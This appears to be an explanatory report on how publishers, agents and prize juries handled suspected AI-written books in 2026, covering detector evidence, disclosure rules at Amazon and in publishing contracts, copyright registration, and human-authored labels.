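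| Texts | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| Engineering articles, 2024 | 1.1% |
| Engineering articles, 2025 | 3.7% |
| EMNLP papers | 40% |
| ICLR submissions | 64% |

No engineering article from 2015 to 2022 contained such a statement, and only one from 2023 did. The search would miss unusually worded statements, so the real shares are somewhat higher. Most of the statements came from articles published by Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration on generative AI. The study concludes that its figures largely reflect where publishers ask for disclosure.

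In 2024, 1.1% of engineering articles contained a disclosure statement, while Gray's minimum estimate of LLM use across all fields was above 10%. If engineers used models at least that much, no more than about one in nine of those users disclosed it. Siler's estimate of 57% for 2025 would imply about one in 15. Both comparisons mix fields and journals, so they give only the order of magnitude.

Journal policies alone seem to do little to increase disclosure. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) reports He and Bu's finding that about 70% of the journals they analysed had a policy on language models, but only about 0.1% of the full texts they examined from 2023 onwards contained an explicit disclosure.

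The high rates at the two conferences suggest that many authors disclose LLM use when a venue asks, although neither conference enforced its rules strictly. Computer scientists may also be more willing than others to admit using the tools. But disclosures don't always describe what the authors did. The same statement appeared in 95 ICLR submissions.

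## What have publishers done when a book was flagged?

Few authors declare AI use, so publishers and prize juries in 2026 mostly came to suspect it through readers, journalists or a detector. In most of the public disputes, someone then dropped the book. Nobody has publicly established how much of any disputed novel or story a language model wrote, and every accused author who has replied on record denies having had a model write the work.

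### *Shy Girl* (March)

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* before Hachette UK published it in autumn 2025. Orbit, a Hachette imprint, planned an American edition for April 2026. Readers had been complaining for months about the prose and what they saw as a lack of depth, according to Publishers Weekly. Hachette removed the book from its website on 19 March, shortly after the *New York Times* approached the publisher with evidence of AI use.

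Somers (2026) reported in *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated* that, according to Hachette, Orbit decided to cancel the book before the newspaper's article appeared. The newspaper's questions could still have prompted the decision. Thad McIlroy, an industry consultant, finds it hard to believe that nobody connected with the book at Hachette knew about the complaints, because publishers buy self-published books mainly for the online talk around them.

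Ballard told the *Times* that her writing was original and that a friend who edited the book had used generative AI without her knowledge. That would make the novel AI-edited, though the *Times* reported evidence that AI had largely written it. The obvious way to test her account would be to check a draft from before the friend's edit, but Publishers Weekly doesn't report that Hachette asked for one. It also doesn't describe the newspaper's evidence. Hachette cited its commitment to "original creative expression and storytelling". McIlroy objects that Hachette cancelled the book without giving Ballard a chance to defend herself.

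### A prize story and a book with false quotations (May)

In May, readers pointed out that Pangram scored Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove" as 100% AI-generated. The story was one of five winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and the literary magazine *Granta*, which co-presents the prize, had published it. *Granta* and the Commonwealth Foundation both stood by the story and replied that detectors are imperfect, although the Foundation said it was reviewing its selection process. The Authors Guild's account of the case, published that month, includes no reply from Nazir.

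Pangram has wrongly flagged almost no human writing in large tests, so pointing out that detectors make mistakes is a weak defence against this particular score. The better defence is that the error rate can be higher for some writers than the low average. The organisers could have checked whether Nazir is one of them by running his older stories through the same software, if he has any from before ChatGPT. It isn't publicly known whether they did.

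The *New York Times* identified more than half a dozen fabricated or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a nonfiction book by Steven Rosenbaum about AI's effects on truth. Rosenbaum acknowledged the errors, called them accidental and said he had begun his own investigation.

Anyone can check a quotation by looking for it in the source or asking the person who supposedly said it. A false quotation is a fault in the book whether a chatbot or a careless researcher produced it, so a publisher can act without deciding who wrote the prose. But false quotations are weak evidence of who wrote it. Rosenbaum could have written every other sentence himself and taken the quotations from a chatbot he was using for research.

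### Jerry Falade's crime novel (July)

Falade, a doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University, reportedly sold two books to Minotaur, a crime imprint of Macmillan, for $2.4 million after 14 publishers bid. After rumours of AI use, his agency, Europa Content, withdrew the manuscript on 29 July. These details come mainly from the blog SmarterArticles, which quotes both sides.

Marc Gerald, the agent who had championed the novel, said the agency had asked Falade about AI use while offering the book to publishers and could no longer substantiate what he had told it. The agency indicated that parts of his account had changed. Gerald also said Europa had found Falade's explanation clear and credible at the time, so it did not run a detector.

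Some trade publications reported running their own Pangram checks. According to Falade, a journalist also put the unpublished book through a detector without asking him. The resulting report listed 18 contrasts of the "not X, but Y" kind and 46 em dashes. If that count covered a whole 90,000-word novel, the rate would be about one dash every 2,000 words, which is lower than that of many human novelists.

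Falade denies writing the book with AI. He says he used an open-source model on his own computer for research, including questions about the chemistry of disposing of a body, and that the story, structure and voice are his. He also complains that once the rumours began, "no one asked me anything". Gerald's statement that the agency had questioned him may not contradict this, because it refers to the earlier period when the book was on offer. Europa said it couldn't confirm how the manuscript had developed, but never said that a model had written the novel. It isn't public which parts of Falade's account changed.

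### Thélyson Orélien's novel (September to November)

Orélien had the most to lose. *C'était ça ou mourir* was the greatest success in the history of its Quebec publisher, Boréal, founded in 1963, and rights had already sold in about twenty countries (Le Nouvelliste, *Haitian writer Thélyson Orélien nominated for the 2026 Goncourt Prize*, 2026). Grasset published it in France on 19 August, and on 2 September the Académie Goncourt put it on a first list of 16 novels. The winner receives about €10, but the prize can add hundreds of thousands of copies to a book's sales (Murua, *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy*, 2026).

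After accusations spread online, the academy removed the novel on 25 September, saying its role was to honour literature written by humans. Orélien denied using AI, called the campaign against him racially motivated and promised a file to prove he had written the book, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*.

The academy also gave plagiarism as a reason, according to AFP's *L'Académie Goncourt retire le roman de Thélyson Orélien* (2026). Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale* (2026) reported that Orélien has admitted copying passages in a 2012 short story and a 2013 opinion piece. Those admissions don't show whether he used a language model a decade later, but they make it harder for a publisher to rely on his word.

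Boréal at first kept selling the novel. In September it announced that it was working with Orélien to document in detail how he had written the manuscript before submitting it. By 17 October he had abandoned the effort (Glorieux, 2026, *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel's origins amid AI allegations*). Renaud Roussel, Boréal's co-director, said that both the idea and the decision to stop were Orélien's, although Boréal would have preferred to give definitive answers. The company still expected a new printing the following week.

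Four days later Boréal cut ties with him and said it would neither reprint the novel nor publish any more of his books. The publisher explained that the metadata of some documents showed AI use during the writing (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026, *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after finding evidence of AI use*). Metadata is information that a program stores in a file alongside the text, such as the creation date and the name of the software. According to Friedman, these documents were early versions of the manuscript.

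This evidence doesn't depend on style, so it doesn't implicate a writer just because their natural prose resembles a chatbot's. But it is much less specific about how AI was used than some headlines suggested. Euronews' *Thélyson Orélien row* (2026) reported that AI had been used to write the novel, while Boréal said it couldn't establish how Orélien had used it. A marker in a file might come from a chapter drafted by a chatbot or from a paragraph pasted into one for correction. Boréal's findings would be much easier to judge if it published what the markers were and which pages they came from.

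In November Rowohlt cancelled the German edition of Orélien's book, planned for spring 2027, over the undisclosed AI use. The same month, the Goncourt went to Philippe Jaenada, who had told the jury that ChatGPT wrote a sentence in his novel. The two cases differ in the amount of text at issue, and the jury heard about Orélien from his accusers rather than from him.

### "The Blue Fighter" and *Wild Horse Country* (October and November)

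In October the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the $13,000 Caine Prize for African Writing for his short story "The Blue Fighter". Pangram flagged almost all of it, and the journalist Vauhini Vara wrote in *The Atlantic* that it had the personality of a chatbot. Kundizeza says the story is "entirely my work". The Week's *Pangram* (2026), which summarises the dispute, mentions no action by the prize's organisers.

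In November the literary agent Sara O'Keefe withdrew Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, while she was offering it to publishers in several countries. O'Keefe explained her decision in a letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack from Jeff Sneider's newsletter.

Before taking the book on, O'Keefe had asked Mertens whether she had used AI, and Mertens had categorically denied it. The agency's contract prohibits clients from using AI for anything beyond background research. O'Keefe had also run portions of the novel through the Grammarly and Winston AI detectors, and both rated them human-written. Then a British publisher, reportedly the Penguin Random House imprint Cornerstone, ran Pangram on the manuscript and told O'Keefe that the result indicated AI-generated text.

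O'Keefe wrote that she had heard of the concerns at nine that morning. She had since consulted the agency's two managing directors, told Mertens that she could no longer represent her work, and suspended every deal. According to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), the deals she had promised to unwind reportedly included a two-book agreement with Ullstein in Germany, and there were offers from the Netherlands and Italy.

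In a statement reported by The Bookseller, Mertens denies using AI to write the book. She told O'Keefe that she had used Grammarly only for punctuation, grammar and formatting, and showed her the eleven drafts and a notebook. Friedman reports that some agents were angry that O'Keefe had not defended Mertens.

Pangram flagged a novel that two other detectors had passed, possibly in part because O'Keefe gave those two only portions of it. A pass is also usually weaker evidence than a flag, because weak detectors pass a lot of machine text. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the two tools misses half of all LLM-drafted text and never flags human writing. Two passes would then divide the odds of LLM drafting by at most four, while a flag from the detector in the earlier example, which has a 0.5% false positive rate, would multiply them by 180.

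That calculation is only as reliable as the flag, and O'Keefe did not give a percentage or software version, or say which passages Pangram had marked. She also did not mention running Pangram on the eleven drafts. Those results could have shown whether the flagged wording was there from the start or was added in a late revision, when Mertens might have accepted more of Grammarly's suggestions than she realised.

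### What the decisions rested on

The table leaves out the Caine Prize, since no decision about it is on record.

| Work | First signal | Main evidence | What the author concedes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shy Girl* | Complaints from readers | Evidence gathered by the *New York Times* | A friend edited it with AI | Hachette cancelled the US edition |
| "The Serpent in the Grove" | A detector score that readers publicised | Pangram, 100% | No reply reported | The prize and *Granta* stood by it |
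| *The Future of Truth* | Newspaper report | False quotations | Errors, which he calls accidental | The author began an investigation |
| Falade's novel | Rumours in the trade | An account the agency could no longer support | Research with a chatbot | The agency withdrew it |
| *C'était ça ou mourir* | Accusations online | File metadata | Plagiarism in two older pieces | Prizes, Boréal and Rowohlt dropped it |
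| *Wild Horse Country* | A publisher's detector check | Pangram | Grammar and punctuation tools | The agent withdrew it |

A detector score mattered most in the case of *Wild Horse Country*, though a contract was also a factor. Mertens had promised not to use AI, and after Pangram's result contradicted her, she had to show that she had kept the promise, which drafts cannot fully prove. Falade was in a similar position, without any detector score from his own agency. Europa's reason was that it could no longer vouch for him.

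The outcomes don't closely follow the strength of the evidence. Nazir's story had a detector score of 100% and kept its prize, while Falade lost a reported $2.4 million deal even though his agency had not run a detector. The decision-makers' own stakes seem to explain more. *Granta* and the Foundation had already honoured the story, so withdrawing it would have meant admitting a mistake. An agent needs editors to trust what she tells them about the next manuscript, and she can protect that trust by quickly withdrawing a doubtful one.

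Accused authors also had very unequal amounts of time to respond. Orélien had weeks to assemble a record with his publisher's help, and Boréal had an outside specialist examine his files before it acted. Mertens appears to have lost her agent within hours. This difference in procedure is unrelated to the accuracy of any software.

In their own accounts, Ballard describes editing by someone else, Falade describes research and Mertens describes grammar correction. If all three are telling the truth, none of their books is LLM-drafted. But each use could leave a trace, in the text or in the author's account of the work, that an agent might later find suspicious. Hachette, Europa and O'Keefe haven't released enough information to show whether these accounts are true.

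Falade and Orélien both say that race played a part. Falade objects to what he sees as an assumption that a Black writer's successful work can't be his own. Nobody outside the industry knows how often publishers have the same suspicions about white authors and deal with them quietly, so the public cases can't settle whether race mattered and are a poor guide to ordinary practice. In September, Friedman (2026) argued in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts* that the panic online bore little resemblance to what happens at agencies and publishing houses.

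### The Authors Guild's case for a hearing

The Authors Guild tested five detectors in May and used the results to write rules for publishers. It says publishers should be extremely cautious with detectors and never rely on them exclusively. They should disclose their method, track their software's current accuracy, and give an accused author a full and fair opportunity to respond. The Guild also says they should never cancel a contract or withdraw a book because of an accusation or a detector's result alone. It considers doing so a material breach, a violation serious enough for the author to treat the contract as broken and claim damages.

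In October, the Authors Guild published *AI Best Practices for Publishers*, a guide to using detectors and dealing with undisclosed AI use. The Guild notes that publishers have already cancelled several books for ostensibly containing AI-generated text, and that many authors fear that editors or readers will falsely accuse them. It also asks authors to be transparent about their use of AI.

The Guild argues that a publisher that cancels a book over a detection score treats the author as guilty until she proves otherwise, and that the earlier drafts an honest writer is most likely to have may not be enough proof. It does not defend machine-written books. In its response to the Ballard case, *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*, it warned authors that anyone who uses a major language model supports a product built on pirated books.

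No court has tested the claim about breach, and its strength would depend on the wording of each contract. If a contract banned AI use and the author had used it, she would have broken the contract first, and the publisher would need only enough evidence to convince a court of that. This evidence could include a detector's score. The Guild's position is strongest when a publisher has only a score and the author offers to answer questions.

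It also covers fewer of the 2026 cases than it first seems to. Hachette, Boréal and Rowohlt had books under contract, but Boréal cited metadata rather than a score. Agents withdrew the novels by Falade and Mertens, and the Guild's rules for publishers don't bind an agent, a prize jury or a journalist with a copy of the manuscript. In *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection*, Kelly Farber, a literary scout who recommends books to foreign publishers, calls for agents to act together because of what she describes as witch hunts in the industry. Orna Ross, who directs the Alliance of Independent Authors, also discusses due process in an October interview with Lynch (2026), in *The detection wars*.

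Others want publishers to use detectors more. *How to avoid AI disasters like “Shy Girl”*, a post on Josh Bernoff's blog, recommends running every submitted text through one, while accepting that detectors miss some AI text and flag some human writing. Bernoff treats a flag as a reason for suspicion, to weigh alongside the author's own statement of how she used AI. This is easier to reconcile with the Guild's rules than it sounds. If a publisher checks a manuscript before offering a contract and then asks about the flagged passages, a false alarm leads only to an awkward conversation for the author. Mertens's book was flagged, perhaps wrongly, after foreign publishers had agreed to buy it.

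Routine checks would still produce false accusations. A publisher that scanned 5,000 human-written manuscripts a year with a 0.5% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 25 of them, so it would need someone to read the flagged pages and talk to the authors. Friedman suggests that the editor open by saying that AI seems to have been involved and asking how the author used it.

### Why publishers act without proof

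Publishers have a commercial reason to worry about AI text even when nobody has been dishonest. American copyright law doesn't protect material that a machine produced without enough human authorship, as the US Copyright Office said in guidance in March 2023. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which left in place a ruling that copyright requires a human author. SmarterArticles argues that this explains publishers' caution. A publisher that pays seven figures for a novel is buying the exclusive right to sell it, and if a model wrote some of the chapters, competitors might be free to copy them.

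Concern about copyright is a good reason to ask authors how they worked, but a weaker reason to cancel a book, because a novel with a few machine-worded paragraphs would keep its protection for almost all of the remaining text. The blog's explanation that this concern motivated the decisions is also an inference. In public, Hachette, Rowohlt and the Goncourt academy all spoke about creativity, authorship or literature by humans.

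Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, thinks such limits on AI tend to reflect a market position more than an ethical principle. She points out that Hachette became concerned about *Shy Girl* after readers and reviewers had begun to push back. She also notes that Hachette says on its website that it uses AI to generate short marketing texts, among other things. The company bases this on a distinction between "operational" and "creative" tasks, which it admits is difficult to draw.

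Evidence on whether a scandal damages sales is mixed. Boréal said sales of Orélien's novel had slowed since the controversy began but gave no figures, while the Quebec bookshop chain Renaud-Bray had seen no significant change. According to The Week's summary, the *Wall Street Journal* suggests the largest American publishers have avoided sweeping statements on AI partly because they are waiting to see whether readers care.

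Publishers may care most about whether they can trust the author. An editor who sees Pangram's labels switch between human and AI throughout a manuscript may wonder, as Friedman puts it, whether the book is worth the risk and whether the writer will be open about AI in future. The editor can have that worry without being certain who wrote which sentence. This makes the author's first answer about AI use very important, and Falade's case shows how changing that answer later can end a deal without any finding about the text. After the Ballard case, the agents Jennifer Weltz and Hannah Bowman told Publishers Weekly that they wanted authors, agents and publishers to talk openly about AI before a dispute arises.

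### Lawsuits

None of these disputes appears to have gone to court. Ballard said in March that she was pursuing legal action, and Mertens was taking legal advice in November, according to Entangled Text. As of 27 November, Friedman knew of no lawsuit against a publisher, agent or detection company. The Authors Guild offers legal help to members who have been falsely accused.

Friedman's explanation is that litigation is slow, that most writers can't pay for it, and that lawyers or organisations would probably have come forward if they expected to win. She also points to discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. An author who sued could have to produce her drafts, messages and chatbot histories. Those records might show what a detector can't, but they would also let the other side's lawyers see her whole way of working. The publisher might have to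 disclose how it used its software and why it decided that a score was enough.

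## What must authors of trade and self-published books disclose?

An author who self-publishes through Amazon must tell the company if AI wrote any of the text. An author with a publishing contract has usually promised that the book is her own work, and she may break that promise by not disclosing AI-drafted passages. Neither author has to tell readers, who learn about AI use only if the author, publisher or retailer chooses to disclose it.

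### What Amazon asks for

Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service, has required authors to declare AI-generated content since 6 September 2023, according to The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content*. The rule covers text, images and translations. Authors make the declaration when they publish a new book or republish one they have edited.

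Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* require authors to declare AI-generated content but not AI-assisted content. Content is "AI-generated" if an AI tool created it, even if the author edited it substantially afterwards. It is "AI-assisted" if the author created it and used AI only for ideas or to edit, refine or check it.

This is close to the distinction between LLM-drafted and AI-edited prose, and it has some odd results. The romance author Coral Hart would have to declare her books even if her proofreader rewrote most of the sentences. A novelist who asked a model to reword every line of her own draft would not have to, although most of the published wording might be the model's. An author who wrote a novel in Spanish without AI and had a model translate it into English would have to declare the translation. The rule also sets no minimum amount of AI text, so if Jaenada had published his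 novel through KDP, he would have had to declare its one sentence by ChatGPT.

Amazon can seldom check a declaration from the text alone, because a detector may be unable to distinguish AI-drafted text from AI-polished text. It enforces all its content guidelines with machine learning, other automation and human reviewers. It can ask for more information before a book goes on sale, and can reject or remove a book that breaks the guidelines. When it removes a book, it tells the author, who can appeal. The guidelines set no separate penalty for failing to declare AI content.

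Amazon does not publish the declarations, though the Authors Guild has said it hopes Amazon will. KDP authors can therefore say nothing to readers about using AI, but they may not be free to lie about it. Amazon forbids book descriptions meant to mislead customers, so describing a machine-drafted novel as "written entirely by hand" would probably break its rules.

### Other retailers and distributors

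IngramSpark, the self-publishing service of the book distributor Ingram, bars "content generated using artificial intelligence or mass-produced processes", as quoted in Foster's *Publishing's Thoughts on AI*. Most independent bookshops and libraries in the US buy from Ingram, so the rule affects whether they can easily order a self-published book. An author could declare a machine-drafted novel to Amazon and sell it there, but the same book would be ineligible at IngramSpark.

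It is unclear how strictly Ingram applies the rule. According to Foster, industry commentators think it is aimed mainly at mass-produced junk. Ingram also publishes advice for authors on using AI. In 2024 it briefly removed a book about AI in publishing by the consultant Thad McIlroy, then restored it after he challenged the decision. Authors can appeal removals.

The American bookshop chain Barnes & Noble removes AI-generated books from its online store if it discovers them, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Its chief executive, James Daunt, drew criticism in May 2026 for saying that the chain would stock AI books if customers wanted them. He later said that it doesn't currently sell them and goes to "great lengths" to avoid doing so.

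### What an author promises in a contract

Authors with a traditional publisher seldom fill in a form like Amazon's. Their duty comes mainly from the contract's representations and warranties, which are legally binding promises about the book. One standard promise is that the text is original to the author. This wording protects publishers against plagiarism and long predates chatbots.

The Authors Guild argues that when an author promises in a contract that a book is original, that promise already covers AI. It reads "original" as copyright law does, where a work needs a human author. If a book contains more than a minimal amount of AI-generated text and the author hasn't told the publisher, the publisher may be entitled to end the contract. The Guild thinks an author may also break the promise by using a plot generated entirely by AI or adopting AI-generated characters wholesale, even if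 the author wrote every sentence.

The argument is strongest for unrevised machine drafts, since an author who pastes in a chapter from a chatbot has not created its wording. It is weaker for a machine-drafted chapter that she rewrote several times, and weaker still for one that she wrote and AI polished. The Authors Guild seems to recognise that the old wording leaves room for doubt. When it revised its model contract clauses, it explained that its new clause on AI would make it clear to authors that "original to the author" means the author, and not AI, wrote the text.

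Some smaller publishers have written explicit rules. *A Public Announcement Concerning Generative AI* (2026), from the speculative fiction publisher IFWG Publishing, promises that the company will never publish text or images created in any way by generative AI, and says all its contracts now contain clauses to enforce this. The company accepts modern tools that help writers without replacing them, but it doesn't specify which tools it means. Another publisher, quoted in Risk Management Magazine's *Recent Publishing Controversy Highlights Companies' Need for AI Use Policies*, has a clause banning AI-generated content but says that applying it is "more nuanced" than a blanket ban.

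Coach House Books, a Canadian literary press, asks writers to be upfront about any AI-generated material. Its editorial director, Alana Wilcox, considers the available detectors unreliable, according to McGrath's *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated* (2026). Austrian publishers have adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use to the publisher, which then decides what to tell readers. Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026) reports that they had considered an "AI-free" sticker for books but rejected it as unworkable.

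Literary prizes set their own rules on AI, so an author who discloses using it may be eligible for one prize and barred from another. According to Foster, the association behind the Nebula Awards for science fiction and fantasy first proposed that authors disclose LLM use and that voters be told. Within hours of a backlash, it instead banned works that an LLM had written in whole or in part. The World Fantasy Award also excludes any work made with generative AI. The Romance Writers of America's award allows grammar checks and copy-editing but bars text that AI created without "substantive creative input" from a person. The Hugo Awards have no standing rule on AI in submitted work.

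### What the five largest US publishers have said

In June 2025 more than 70 authors, including Dennis Lehane and Lauren Groff, asked the five largest American publishers to promise that they would never release books "created by machines" (Michigan Public, 2025). None has made such a sweeping promise. Foster found that only Simon & Schuster responded to the letter, saying it took the concerns seriously, and that none of the five had a public, house-wide rule forbidding authors to use AI tools.

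| Publisher | Authors' use of AI | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Hachette | Requires original work and asks authors to disclose AI involvement | No public position |
| Penguin Random House | No public house-wide ban; sees AI as a tool, not a replacement for authors | Says openly that it uses them |
| Simon & Schuster | No public house-wide ban | Rejects conclusions about authorship drawn from them |
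| HarperCollins | No public house-wide ban | No public position |
| Macmillan | No public house-wide ban | No public position |

Hachette's request that authors disclose AI use became widely known when it cancelled *Shy Girl*, but accounts of its scope differ. In the statement quoted by Writeo, a writing-software company, Hachette "asks for disclosure of AI involvement". Risk Management Magazine describes a stricter policy that requires authors to disclose any use of AI during the writing process. Read literally, either version covers research and grammar correction, which Amazon's KDP exempts. For example, a Hachette author would be expected to disclose asking a chatbot for the name of a Victorian street.

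Soon after Hachette cancelled *Shy Girl* in March, Friedman wrote that she didn't believe any of the five publishers made widespread institutional use of detectors. By September, she reported that Penguin Random House had said on the record that it used detection software, and she guessed that many other publishers did so without saying. A publisher can use a detector to learn something about a manuscript that the author hasn't told it, but the result doesn't replace a disclosure.

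*The Atlantic* wrote that H.M. Wolfe's romance *Daggermouth*, acquired by Simon & Schuster, contained hallmarks of AI use, citing a Pangram result from the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. Wolfe denies the allegation, and nothing public establishes that an LLM drafted the book. Simon & Schuster told the *Wall Street Journal* that it stood behind her. According to To Vima, it also said that no one should draw conclusions from tools "shown to produce false positives". Two of the five publishers have thus taken nearly opposite public positions on the same kind of evidence.

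These publishers have added contract language about a different risk, that AI companies will train models on their books. Hershberger (2024), in *Some Publishers Begin to Add AI Language to Contracts*, reported that Penguin Random House, Hachette and Macmillan had wording available in which they promise not to use or license a book for AI training without the author's permission, though in many cases an author or agent has to ask for it. HarperCollins reportedly agreed to license some older nonfiction to Microsoft for training, at $5,000 a title for three years, split equally with authors who opt in. These terms limit what the publisher may do with the manuscript and place no duty on its author.

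An executive at one of the five told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had decided against specific wording on AI because the technology changes quickly and norms differ between imprints and editors. Without such wording, an author's duty depends on the general promise of originality and on what her editor asks. Authors at different imprints of the same company could get different answers about the same use of a chatbot.

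### The Authors Guild's advice and model clauses

The Authors Guild updated its best practices for writers on 12 May 2026. According to The Human2AI's *Authors Guild updates AI best practices for writers* (2026), the new version places uses of AI along a spectrum and doesn't prohibit them. The Guild warns that undisclosed AI text may break the promise of originality. It also gives guidance on using AI for research or as a sounding board, and on using models fine-tuned on the author's own work.

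After the *Shy Girl* case, the Authors Guild advised authors that they must tell the publisher about any AI-generated text, characters or plot in a manuscript and make sure that the contract reflects it. It also said they should disclose to readers if AI generated more than a minimal amount of the text. Disclosure to the publisher can be a contractual obligation, while the Guild considers disclosure to readers a matter of professional ethics.

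An earlier version of the Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Authors* gave more detail on disclosure to readers. It said authors should disclose their use of AI if they had followed a detailed AI-generated outline of plot, setting and characters, even if they wrote the sentences themselves, or if they had fine-tuned a model on their own books and used it to write a new one. It suggested that they could name the AI as an author or mention it in the front matter, introduction or acknowledgements. Brainstorming and copy-editing did not require disclosure. The Guild was lobbying for a law to make disclosure of AI-generated content mandatory.

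Friedman describes the Guild's guidelines as conservative and cautionary, and notes that not all writers agree with the risks and assumptions in them. The Guild's case for caution is largely legal. Authors who have promised original work are at risk if a publisher reads that promise strictly, and telling the publisher beforehand removes most of that risk. This is a good reason to disclose machine-drafted text to a publisher, but it doesn't by itself justify telling readers, because the author has no contract with them. The Guild argues for telling readers on grounds of honesty, saying that they feel cheated when they discover that a machine wrote a book they thought was a person's.

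For contracts, the Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* offer wording that authors and publishers can adopt. The main clause has three parts:

1. The publisher can't require the author to use generative AI or to work from AI-generated text.
2. The author must tell the publisher if the manuscript includes any AI-generated text.
3. The manuscript may not contain more than a set amount of it. The Guild offers two versions of the limit, "de minimis" (a trivial amount) and 5%.

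The two limits differ widely. In a 90,000-word novel, 5% is 4,500 words, roughly a chapter, which few people would call trivial. The clause also doesn't say whether a paragraph that a model reworded counts as AI-generated, so a book that a model polished throughout could count as 0% or 100% AI-generated.

If a publisher checked the 5% limit with a detector, a novel of 300 windows could have at most 15 flagged windows. An honest author could exceed that if the detector tends to misjudge her style, so a publisher that adopts the clause would need to agree with the author on how to measure the 5%.

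Other model clauses limit the publisher's use of AI. One forbids substantial AI editing of a manuscript but allows basic spelling and grammar checks. An author who has promised originality has good reason to want this, because the publisher's software could otherwise put machine wording into her book. Another clause requires written permission before the publisher uploads a manuscript to consumer-facing AI systems for purposes such as "assessments". That might cover an editor who pastes a novel into a public detector, though the clause doesn't mention detectors. Others require the author's written consent before the publisher uses AI to translate the book or narrate the audiobook. A human translator may still use AI as a tool if she controls and approves every word.

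### Copyright registration

American copyright protects only what a person has written, so the US Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance requires applicants to disclose AI-generated content that is more than de minimis (trivial). On the application, the author claims the parts she wrote and excludes the AI-generated parts. She can also claim her selection and arrangement of the whole. If she has already registered a book without mentioning AI text, she should file a correction.

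Suppose a model drafted two chapters of a novel, 9,000 words out of 90,000, and the author barely changed them. Her copyright registration would cover the other 81,000 words and her arrangement of the book. The publisher would have a strong claim against anyone who copied the whole novel, but a much weaker one against someone who copied only those two chapters.

AI editing affects copyright less. Friedman explains that an author who asks a model to change her text keeps the copyright in the original but gets none in the wording the model adds. A novelist who uses Claude to correct her commas loses almost no protection. If she accepts a complete rewording, she may have a valid copyright in her unpublished draft but a doubtful one in parts of the published text.

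Publishers have reason to ask authors about AI-drafted text, because they often handle the copyright registration and only the author knows which chapters a machine drafted. The Authors Guild warns that knowingly leaving AI-generated content out of an application can amount to fraud on the Copyright Office. The omission can also undermine an infringement suit. The owner of an American work generally has to register it before suing, and a court can disregard the registration if the applicant knew it contained an error that would have led the Office to refuse registration. An honest mistake doesn't have this effect, but the machine-written passages remain unprotected either way.

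A publisher that wants to protect its investment therefore needs to know which passages an AI model drafted and which it reworded. Amazon's form exempts rewording, and the Guild's model clause doesn't mention it.

### Labels that readers can see

Publishers and Amazon rarely tell readers what they learn about AI use, so writers' organisations offer marks that identify books written by people. The table compares three schemes.

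| Scheme | What it allows | Who checks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Authored, Authors Guild (US) | Books that a person wrote, not software | Nobody; the author signs a statement | Free for members; other authors pay, and publishers buy batches |
| Human Authored, Writers' Union of Canada | AI for assistive uses such as research and outlining | The author certifies her own book | Not reported |
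| Books by People (UK) | Books by publishers that it certifies as producing human-written work | The company assesses the publisher | Not reported |

The Authors Guild launched its Human Authored mark in January 2025 for members only. It has since opened the scheme to publishers and to other authors for books published in the US, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. The Writers' Union of Canada now offers Human Authored labels to its almost 3,000 members. Entangled Text reported in November 2026 that Belgian publishers were considering a no-AI mark of their own.

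These marks describe who wrote the text, but buyers could easily mistake them for a promise that the author never used AI. Under the Canadian rules, a novelist could have a chatbot research the setting and help with the outline and still use the mark. That is a reasonable rule, since readers who object to machine prose mostly care about the sentences, but readers who object to any use of AI would need a different mark.

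Critics mainly object that nobody verifies the author's statement. A writer in The Spectator Australia argues that these marks make it easy for dishonest authors to pass off AI-generated books as human, and would prefer watermarks that AI companies add at the source, though many models add none. An unchecked statement can still be informative if dishonest authors hesitate to sign it. If 30% of authors who wrote their own books used the mark and only 10% of those with machine-drafted books did, seeing it would multiply the odds of a human author by three. The odds would not change if both groups used it equally often. A missing mark is no evidence of AI use, because most books don't carry one.

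Books by People does more checking, combining human evaluation, text analysis and a review of the publisher's editorial process (Publishers Weekly, 2025). Certified publishers receive a stamp for their covers, an identification number and a place in a public directory. Four independent British presses joined as founding partners, and the first certified book was Gonzalo C. Garcia's *Telenovela*, from Galley Beggar Press. The editorial review gives readers a reason to trust a publisher's procedures, but an author can still deceive a careful publisher about one book.

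In October 2026, the Society of Authors, a British writers' organisation, announced a charter for the whole industry, including agents, publishers and prize bodies. Albanese (2026) reports in *Authors, Industry Groups Announce Global ‘Charter’* that signatories agree to write and publish a policy on which uses of AI they permit and what people must disclose. They also promise to be transparent when AI-generated content forms "a material part" of a published work. A human-authored mark, by contrast, tells readers that a work contains no machine text. The usefulness of the transparency promise will depend on what each signatory considers material.

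Publishers can already report AI use to retailers and libraries through ONIX, a standard format for data about books. It includes a code for recording an AI in place of a named contributor, such as an author or translator. The code suits a book that a model drafted or translated better than one that it polished, and retailers decide whether to show the code to customers.

### Books that say so

A few books have credited AI prominently. The cover of *Impromptu* (2023), a book about AI by the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, lists the author as Hoffman "with GPT-4". The Canadian novelist Stephen Marche used the name Aidan Marchine for *Death of an Author* (2023), a murder mystery he described as about 95% machine-generated. AI was part of both books' appeal, so Hoffman and Marche had little reason to hide its use.

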